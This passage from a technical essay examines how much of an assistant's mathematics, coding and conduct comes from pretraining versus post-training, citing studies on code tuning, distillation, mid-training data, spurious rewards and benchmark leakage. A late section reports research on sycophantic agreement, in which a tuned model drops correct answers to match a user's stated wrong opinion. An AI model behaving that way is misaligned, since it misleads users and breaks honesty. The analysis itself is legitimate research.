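| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
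| Gemma 7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

Code helped all six models on average, but not on every kind of task. The researchers give a full breakdown for Llama 1 and Llama 2, which gained most on symbolic tasks, such as joining the first letters of several words. With instruction data that was all code instead of none, Llama 2 13B improved from 29.1% to 54.7% on that task, and from 52.3% to 74.7% on tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people may have flipped it. Logical reasoning also improved, mostly when the share of code rose from none to half.

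Arithmetic did not benefit in the same way. Models tuned only on code did worst, and those tuned on no code or on data that was half code did best. Llama 2 13B's GSM8K score fell from 28.1% with no code to 22.1% with only code. Fine-tuning on code is therefore unlikely to explain much of an assistant's lead in mathematics.

Writing programs to find the answer doesn't fully explain the gains on other tasks. When the code-tuned Llama 2 13B corrected a mistake by the model tuned without code, it answered in plain text 90.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for Llama 1 13B. These counts cover only corrections, not problems where the code-tuned model made a new mistake.

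Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the code examples as eliciting reasoning that the models already had. Ten thousand conversations about programming do seem unlikely to teach a model to track coins. Llama 2 13B's earlier score of 52.3% on a question with two possible answers also suggests that it was mostly guessing, perhaps because it didn't work through the flips in order. But the study has no scores for the base models with worked examples in their prompts. If such a prompt also raised Llama 2 13B's score to about 75%, that would be much better evidence for elicitation than the ablation is.

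### Leaving out the reasoning traces

Training on reasoning traces can improve an assistant's mathematics and coding even if it later learns to answer without them. Ettinger and colleagues tuned one version of Olmo 3 7B on the Instruct data alone and another on the Think data and then the Instruct data. Adding the Think stage raised MATH from 60.3% to 65.9%, GSM8K from 87.6% to 91.1% and HumanEval from 63.8% to 68.7%, while AlpacaEval stayed at 27%. The version with traces also had much more training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the extra problems.

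In a smaller experiment, Hugging Face tuned the SmolLM3 base model on examples with traces, examples without them, or both. A line in the prompt set whether the model should reason at length. It found that training on examples for one mode had little effect on most scores in the other. If the traces had taught a general skill, short answers should have improved too. However, the set had only about 30,000 traces, compared with over two million in Olmo 3 Think's data, and most came from ordinary conversations rather than mathematics.

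The finished SmolLM3 scores 36.7% on AIME 2025 with its reasoning mode on and 9.3% with it off. On LiveCodeBench, Hugging Face reports 30.0% with reasoning on and 15.2% with it off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the difference comes entirely from elicitation, and testing the model only with reasoning off would badly underestimate it.

Olmo 3 7B is an even clearer case. The table shows one training sequence, in which AI2 tuned the model on reasoning traces and then turned it into an assistant that answers directly.

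| Olmo 3 7B after | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Think data | 94.4 | 69.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on Instruct data | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Preference training | 79.6 | 23.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.3 | 44.3 |

The model scored 69.6% on AIME in the first row. Fine-tuning on more than two million examples without traces then hid most of that ability or damaged it. The later stages, which raised accuracy from 6.7% to 44.3%, probably brought much of it back. Without the first row, the last three would look like strong evidence that post-training added ability. Most assistants have no earlier score available, so a model that scores 6.7% after fine-tuning may be capable of ten times as much.

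### Answers from a stronger model

An ablation is especially hard to interpret when a stronger model wrote the answers. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to Tülu 3's persona mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The reasoning traces for Olmo 3 Think come mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3 32B wrote some of SmolLM3's. Training on these answers is distillation, which can teach a model new methods, as the repeated-sampling experiments suggested.

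Suppose the teacher and the base model assign similar probabilities to most tokens in a 2,000-token solution, but at 100 positions the teacher writes a token to which it assigns eight times the probability that the base model does. Each of these tokens carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information that the base model lacked, or 300 bits in all. Some of that information will concern style, but some could concern a useful substitution or a way of checking the result. Hundreds of thousands of such solutions could contain a lot of mathematics that is new to the base model.

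In early experiments, Ettinger and colleagues tuned a version of OLMo 2 on 100,000 examples with reasoning traces, and it scored 74.6% on MATH. OLMo 2's released assistants, which predate this kind of data, scored 30.1% with 7 billion parameters and 49.2% with 32 billion. The traces may not account for the whole difference, because the version they tuned was an internal one that may have had additional base training.

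Distillation also supplied about 70% of the gain that Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning made on AIME 2024. According to *The Smol Training Playbook*, two stages of training on DeepSeek R1's reasoning raised the model's score from 10.0% to 43.3%, and preference training and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.5%. Distillation may have added new ability, which would fit the earlier finding that distilled models solve problems their base models miss in hundreds of attempts. But training on long traces also teaches a model to keep working, which may be enough to solve some problems.

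### Answers from the model itself

Rejection sampling removes the teacher. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and researchers fine-tune the model on its own correct attempts. If s is the model's chance of solving problem x, the training answers follow the distribution

q(y | x) = p(y | x) ÷ s

for correct answers y, and wrong answers have probability zero. Every correct answer becomes 1/s times as likely as before, so the check supplies log₂(1/s) bits. If the model solves a problem once in 16 tries, that is only four bits, compared with 300 in the example with a teacher. As in reinforcement learning, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing.

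If fine-tuning on such answers closes the gap, the model can't have copied its methods from a stronger one. It could still have learned something, because practice on problems it sometimes solves can help with problems it never solved, as in Qu's experiments with digit strings. A direct test would be to tune two copies of a base model on the same set of problems that it sometimes solves, one copy on a teacher's solutions and the other on its own. Any extra gain in the first copy would have to come from the teacher's solutions, although they might have taught it better reasoning habits rather than new mathematics.

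This argument works only if the base model itself writes the answers. Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own attempts, and it raised the MATH score of the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters) from 59.9% to 67.3%. About half of that gain made up for a drop during preference training, before which the model had scored 63.4%. More importantly, the model had already trained on GPT-4o's solutions, so its own attempts could include methods it had learned from GPT-4o. Olmo 3 Instruct's attempts could likewise include methods learned from QwQ-32B, because it had already trained on that model's traces.

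A stronger model's answers can also improve a model that doesn't benefit from imitating them. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. They then used the same reasoning in preference training, as the preferred answers over those of a weaker model. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 69.6% to 74.6% on AIME 2024 and from 67.8% to 75.1% on LiveCodeBench, although MATH fell by two points. Since imitating Qwen3's reasoning did harm, the gain probably came from the contrast between good and bad reasoning, which made the model more likely to use the better methods it already had.

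## Base models already trained on instructions and reasoning traces

Developers now include instructions, solved problems and reasoning traces in base training as well as post-training. A prompted base model may therefore have learned to solve a problem from the kind of examples used to tune assistants, rather than from ordinary text.

### What goes into Olmo 3's mid-training

AI2 publishes the full recipe for Olmo 3, which shows how much instruction data and how many reasoning traces a modern base model is trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version first trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, mainly from crawled web pages and documents. Mid-training then added 100 billion tokens of selected data. A last stage of 50 billion tokens, about two thirds of them from the mid-training mix, prepared the model for long documents.

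Ettinger and colleagues chose the mid-training data through many small trials. In a typical trial, they mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training a model on the mixture, and compared it with a model trained only on web text. Promising datasets went into full trials of 100 billion tokens. They also fine-tuned the resulting models as assistants, so they chose the data partly for how well it prepared a model for post-training.

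| Text in the mid-training mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% |

The reasoning traces and instructions come to about 14.4 billion tokens, eight times as many as in SmolLM3's whole fine-tuning set. They include 1.45 million examples from an expanded version of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, more than Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on. Stronger models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and QwQ, wrote many of the traces, so distillation begins well before post-training.

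Some of the mathematics training data closely resembles the test problems. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the researchers generated 100 similar problems with solutions. In a small trial, this set raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Another set, which AI2 had originally made to improve GSM8K scores, raised them by 38.2 points.

The released base model shows little outward sign of this training. When Ettinger and colleagues kept the chat template's special markers in the instruction data, the model wrote the markers into its own answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero because the grader could no longer parse the answers. So they removed the markers and put a blank line between turns. A base model that seems unfamiliar with chat markers may still have been trained on over a million assistant conversations. Separating turns with blank lines may also help explain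 why Olmo 3 answers so well after a blank line, although a blank line already helped before mid-training.

### What mid-training does to the scores

The table shows scores at the end of each stage of base training. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, is there for comparison.

| Model | After | Mathematics average | MATH (Minerva prompt) | Code average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Pretraining | 23.5 | 12.2 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
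| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 59.8 | 41.4 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Long-document training | 54.4 | 39.8 | 30.6 | 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Pretraining | 48.4 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Mid-training | 69.7 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Long-document training | 61.4 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but it raised the smaller model's mathematics average by 36 points, compared with less than 5 points on MMLU.

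Most of the mathematics gain probably came from the mathematics data rather than the assistant-style text. In one full trial, Ettinger and colleagues left out the instructions and reasoning traces but kept the total number of tokens the same. The mathematics average was 43.1 rather than 48.7, and the code average was 23.3 rather than 24.4. A different trial mix, with extra instructions but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces, averaged only 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix.

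The traces matter more for how the model answers. The "chicken" experiment showed that the word that usually opens them can become a reasoning cue. Wang and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 7B's internal activations during its answers with those on training documents. After the best openings, the answer activations became more similar to those for mid-training reasoning traces. None of the notable increases in similarity involved a pretraining source. A base model that reasons well after two fixed tokens therefore seems to be drawing on a writing style it learned from other models' solutions.

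### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how this kind of preparation affects comparisons between base models. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, rather than training on the test questions themselves. They found signs of the practice in developers' reports from late 2023 onward. The first Qwen models and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by their effect on benchmark scores.

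Meta did not use the GSM8K and MATH training problems in the released Llama 3 models. Qwen's developer has since gone further, using earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of training text, including instructions and questions with answers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted each model's accuracy A to the formula

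A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 solved problems for GSM8K, and measured the newer models' lead again. As a check, they tried to recreate that lead among the older models by fine-tuning only half of a matched comparison.

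| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with fine-tuning over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The remaining half-point differences are not statistically significant. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' original lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when scored on which answer text they assigned the highest probability. They scored clearly higher once the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

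These results show that training on 600,000 solved problems, about 200 million tokens, was enough to cancel a 19-point lead. They don't show that the older models already had the newer models' mathematical ability, because that much training could teach a good deal of arithmetic. A base model will start closer to its assistant if its developer includes such problems early instead of leaving them for post-training.

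A later method needs far less training material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, first trained each model by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In published scores, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B led their base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared when every model received this training. Versions that had learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions kept an advantage, which fits the earlier evidence that distillation can add new ability.

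Training on the test questions could fit the models to those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. The choice of problem for the first step changed scores by less than one point, whereas scores after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. But splitting MATH-500 doesn't keep the test half unseen if the base model saw the whole test in pretraining, and there is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math saw much of it.

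### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B by reinforcement learning with five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
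| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, even though they carried no information about which answers were right. For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only training problems that the model usually got wrong and rewarded it for repeating its mistake. Neither method teaches valid mathematics, so the gains look like strong evidence that the base model could already solve the problems.

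Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

This change can't account for the whole gain if the two accuracies stayed the same. With code in 90% of answers, overall accuracy would be

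0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0% ≈ 57.6%,

a rise of about 8 points rather than 21. The rest must come from better answers within each group, whether through format, recall or something else.

A random reward can still push a model in a consistent direction. The training algorithm uses clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. In a revised version of the study, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours behaviour that is already common. On this account, uninformative rewards can strengthen a useful habit only if the model already has it. The same rewards almost never helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

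### Leaked test problems

If Qwen2.5 had memorized parts of the tests, uninformative rewards could raise its scores by making it recall answers more often. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the beginning of a problem and asking them to continue. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

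The next table shows how often each model, when given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. LiveMathBench is a newer set of mathematics problems, and the table uses a version from May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
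| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math 7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems with part of each problem removed. This is very strong evidence that test problems leaked into its training data. Shao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Training with random rewards raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, but training with rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

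Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions that couldn't have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B on these expressions, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that leaked problems were the main cause of the surprising gains on MATH-500.

Part of the gain was also an artefact of the prompt. The base model did much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, and much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several such studies. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model with worked examples in its prompt.

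Leaked problems may not explain every case. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the view that Qwen2.5 recalls leaked problems, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this as a full explanation because the latter study's training problems came from sources that Qwen2.5-Math's developer doesn't list. This argument is limited because a test can be leaked even when the training problems are clean. The study's training problems also include some from AMC and AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math can complete many AMC problems from memory. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) provides a better counterexample, in which uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle where it almost never reasoned in code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as an open question.

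The leaks are a serious problem for claims about latent mathematical ability, whichever explanation is right. A base model can recall a leaked answer without post-training, so any test of elicitation would count recall as latent ability, even though it is not an ability to solve problems. Several earlier results used Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, including the large recovered shares from power sampling and steering. Power sampling could be especially vulnerable because it favours highly probable answers, and memorized solutions are likely to be highly probable. The Olmo 3 results are safer because Ettinger and colleagues searched the mid-training data for test problems and removed the matches.

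Even a complete benchmark leak doesn't always raise a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their candidate data, and the model did better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked copy, probably because its format didn't match the test's.

### Random rewards before and after mid-training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to test what a base model can already do. They used newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, which rules out leaked answers. They also used OLMo 2 7B, whose published checkpoints allow the same experiment before and after mid-training began.

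| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens of pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5 | Large | 26.8 |

A short period of mid-training made the model far easier to improve without any information about correct answers, but the effect is unstable. Half of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average change across twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average, which may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the released OLMo 2 model.

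A control experiment suggests that the change is in the model rather than in the answers it samples. Mao and colleagues trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When those answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the mid-trained one gained 4.5 points on average and reached 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points and never ended above 9.5%.

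The model improved even without real questions. The researchers took a checkpoint from later in mid-training and replaced each question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random rewards for answers to meaningless questions, and choosing the best of 32 runs supplies only five bits of information, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

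The experiment is clean evidence of latent ability in a base model, but one that had already begun mid-training. When applied to the model from the end of pretraining, correct rewards worked very well and random rewards hardly worked at all. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the relevant skills by then but could not yet readily combine them. They also allow for the simpler possibility that training only makes the mid-trained model produce answers more reliably.

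### Training every stage from scratch

Released models differ in too many ways to show which training stage produced an ability. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) instead trained more than 100 small models from scratch, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and varied one stage at a time. They trained the models first on educational web text, then on mathematical web pages, then on solved problems, and finally by reinforcement learning on other problems.

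In one comparison, all the models had 1 billion parameters, the same 160 billion tokens of general pretraining and the same fine-tuning on 100,000 solved problems. After fine-tuning, a model that had not been trained on mathematical web pages scored 6.0% on a corrected version of GSM8K, while one trained on 50 billion tokens of them scored 19.3%. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised the score to 21.0%, probably because the model forgot less of what it had learned earlier.

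Every model had the same fine-tuning, so a lack of practice with the answer format is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference. The extra text was ordinary web material rather than assistant conversations. The result is therefore better evidence that a late stage of base training can add mathematical ability than a rise in a prompted model's score would be. Doubling general pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens had a much smaller effect, raising average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 12.8% to 14.1% after fine-tuning.

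Reinforcement learning then raised the 160-billion-token model's score from 12.8% to 17.5%, and its pass@16 from 34.5% to 45.1%. It helped less when base training included less mathematics, and with none, it sometimes made the model worse than fine-tuning alone. When Qi and colleagues continued reinforcement learning beyond four passes through the problems, pass@16 fell even as correct answers became more frequent on the problems the model could solve. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more reliable. These models are weak by current standards, and a larger one might benefit more from reinforcement learning.

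### Base models without instruction data

One remedy is to release a base model that has seen no instruction data. Arcee, an AI developer, did so in 2026 with Trinity-Large-TrueBase. Comparing it with the ordinary Trinity Large base model could help show what the later data adds, but any other difference between the two models could also affect their scores. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a late phase of training in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls to a tenth of its peak. A model saved before such a drop can score lower for that reason alone. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by completing the learning-rate schedule for every model they compared.

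Without such controls, the size of the gap depends partly on where a developer draws the line between base training and post-training. Suppose two developers train on the same million solved problems and end up with assistants that score 85%. The first developer uses the problems in post-training, and its base model scores 45%, a gap of 40 points. The second uses them in mid-training, and its base model scores 75%, a gap of 10 points.

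Olmo 3 7B scored 12.2% on MATH at the end of pretraining, 39.8% as a released base model, and 87.3% as an Instruct model after reinforcement learning. The Instruct model's lead is about 47 points over the released base model and about 75 points over the model at the end of pretraining. These figures are rough because the test settings for base models and assistants differ, but more than a third of the larger gap closed before post-training began. A small gap between a current base model and its assistant may therefore show only that the developer moved some of the assistant's training to an earlier stage.

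## What the gap does to claims that assistant behaviour comes from pretraining

A prompted base model can come close to a tuned assistant in conversation, which suggests that most of the assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining. The gap in mathematics and coding is an obvious objection, but its strength depends on whether the two models differ in ability or in behaviour on these tasks.

### The attribution argument

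The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. With a good prompt, a base model behaves much like the assistant its developer tuned from it.
2. The base model's weights have had no post-training.
3. So most of the assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining.

The premise about the weights is true by definition, but it supports the conclusion only if the prompt contributes little and base training contained no assistant-style data. The second condition often fails now because mid-training includes such data.

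The argument also assumes that similar behaviour has similar causes. A base model might decline a dangerous request because an example in its prompt does so, while the tuned assistant gives an identical reply because of something it learned in post-training. A prompted base model can therefore show that pretraining is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the tuned assistant's behaviour came from pretraining.

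Claims that "most" assistant behaviour comes from pretraining have a further problem, because the effects of pretraining and post-training can multiply. Suppose a base model begins 20% of its answers well, gets 80% of those right and gets the others wrong. Its accuracy is 16%. If post-training raises the share of good beginnings to 90% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 72%. Pretraining supplied all of the mathematics, but 56 of the 72 points appeared only after post-training, so no single percentage describes how much of the result comes from each.

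The mathematics and coding gap complicates the claim that a prompted base model and its tuned assistant behave alike, because a lower score can reflect missing skill rather than missing alignment. Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.13 on MT-Bench with URIAL, and its assistant scores 8.00. Some of the lost marks are for wrong sums and broken programs, so the scores don't show that prompting reproduces about three quarters of the assistant's good behaviour. But if every gap is attributed to skill, no score could show that the prompted model behaves differently.

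### MT-Bench without mathematics and coding

The category scores from Zhao and colleagues allow a simple check. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps in the eight categories add up to 14.93 points, of which mathematics and coding contribute 5.30. The average gap is therefore

14.93 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.87

with all eight categories, and

(14.93 − 5.30) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.61

without those two. The table repeats the calculation for the six open pairs with a clear overall gap. The last column keeps only the three categories that depend least on technical skill.

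| Pair | All eight categories | Without mathematics and coding | Humanities, roleplay and writing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.34 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.12 | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.70 | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Without mathematics and coding, 86% of the gap remains for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.2, the gap grows. A lack of mathematical and coding skill therefore can't explain most of the difference on this test, partly because the two categories make up only a quarter of it, though they account for 35% of the total gap for Llama 3.1 8B and 38% for Llama 3 70B.

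The remaining gap of 1.61 points reflects behaviour, other skills and an incomplete prompt. Writing a good essay, for example, takes skill as well as the right behaviour. URIAL also has no follow-up questions, and Zhao and colleagues closed 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's overall gap by adding two-turn examples.

### Whether skill and conduct can be separated

Conduct here means what a model does with the abilities it has, such as whether it answers the question asked, refuses a harmful request or goes along with a user's mistake. Many useful kinds of conduct also require skill. To admit uncertainty at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that an answer may be wrong and a tendency to report it. To check a calculation, it needs the habit of going back over its work and enough arithmetic to notice an error. A model can fail to meet a programmer's specification because it ignores a requirement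 or because it can't write the code.

A wrong answer in arithmetic can come from an assistant's behaviour rather than a lack of mathematical ability. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. A grader would mark both this reply and the well-known claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as wrong, but they attribute the second error to limited ability in the underlying model.

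Tests of conduct have the reverse problem, because a model can pass some of them with no skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their adaptation methods to a version of Olmo 3 7B with random weights. It scored only 1.1% on GSM8K but 26.6% on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, including some that nonsense can satisfy, such as avoiding commas.

Assistant behaviour isn't necessarily easier to bring out than skill, either. After pretraining, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score, five times as many as for its best GSM8K score. These figures are upper limits on the information needed, so the true ratio could differ. They still count against the assumption that instruction following is just a matter of style and that mathematics is harder to bring out.

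Some experiments change a model's behaviour with almost no change in its skill. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, including questions that the image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. Supervised fine-tuning and one form of preference training raised refusal rates to between 84% and nearly 100%, depending on the model and prompt. Scores on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning about images, changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, with no statistically significant changes. The models didn't refuse any of 176 ordinary requests to describe an image. But some replies were mixed rather than clean refusals, so the refusal rates overstate how well the models learned to abstain.

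Conduct is harder to separate from ability on longer tasks. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from two families on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The Qwen3.5 base model often edited the source code and tested its changes, but was weaker at recovering from errors and finishing the job. The MiMo-V2.5 base model more often kept exploring the files and never made an effective edit. Post-trained models edited, tested, recovered from errors and submitted their work more reliably. Recovering from a failed test requires understanding why it failed, so this difference may not be only one of conduct. The base and post-trained models also ran in different software set-ups, so post-training may not explain the whole difference.

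A cleaner approach is to establish what a model can do first, and then measure its conduct only on those problems.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophantic agreement happens when a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, using multiple-choice science questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and still answered correctly when they swapped the options' letters or texts, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its later errors. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one wrong opinion changed the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's answer.

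They traced the effect to particular attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then replaced one head's output in the opinion run with its output from the plain run. The head's effect is

(D_patched − D_opinion) ÷ (D_plain − D_opinion),

where D is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the user's answer. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changes nothing, and 1 means that it fully undoes the opinion's influence.

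A small group of attention heads in the first half of the network carries the opinion stated in the prompt. Later heads retrieve whichever answer the model gives, whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. At least for this behaviour, skill and conduct are partly separable inside the model.

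To find out where the mechanism came from, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Llama 3.1 8B base model with the same questions and screening. For both models, they changed the opinion from "I believe the answer is B" to "The answer is (B)", because the first wording depends on a settled convention about who "I" refers to in a conversation, which a base model may lack.

| | Heads that carry the opinion | Heads that retrieve the answer |
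|---|---|---|
| Shared by both models' top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects, base and tuned | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Mean effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Mean effect in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The mean effects are for the ten strongest heads in the tuned model. This selection could exaggerate the increase, since it favours heads that happened to score high in that model. But the answer-retrieval heads show almost no increase, so the doubling in the opinion heads is probably real.

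Pretraining therefore supplied most of the mechanism, and post-training more than doubled its strength while leaving fact retrieval almost unchanged. This makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to either stage alone. Post-training also increased an undesirable behaviour, so it doesn't only bring out the conduct a developer wants.

The comparison covers one pair of models, and the tuned model kept its chat template, so the prompts were not quite identical. It also measures the strength of a mechanism, not how often each model gives in. A vaguer challenge such as "Are you sure?" seems to work differently, because only four of its ten strongest heads in the tuned model matched those for a stated opinion. Chen and colleagues left out mathematics questions because they expected calculation to rely on other mechanisms, so the result can't be applied directly to the mathematics gap.

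### Seven pairs behind one prompt

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) matched prompts more closely in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They gave seven base models and their assistants the same plain-text prompt and had them judge whether a text met a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The prompt included six worked examples based on three simple rules that were not part of the test. The score measures how well a model's judgements agree with the consensus of a panel of tuned models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

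The researchers divided the criteria by how scores changed with model capability. Scores on some criteria levelled off at a high value within the range tested, while scores on others were still rising or levelled off at a low value. The table gives the assistant's lead over its base model in each group, excluding criteria on which the base model's answers were unusable, for example because it gave the same answer to every text.

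| Pair | Usable criteria | Levelled off high | Still rising | Levelled off low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 0.006 | −0.019 | −0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89% | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
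| All pairs | | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.008 |

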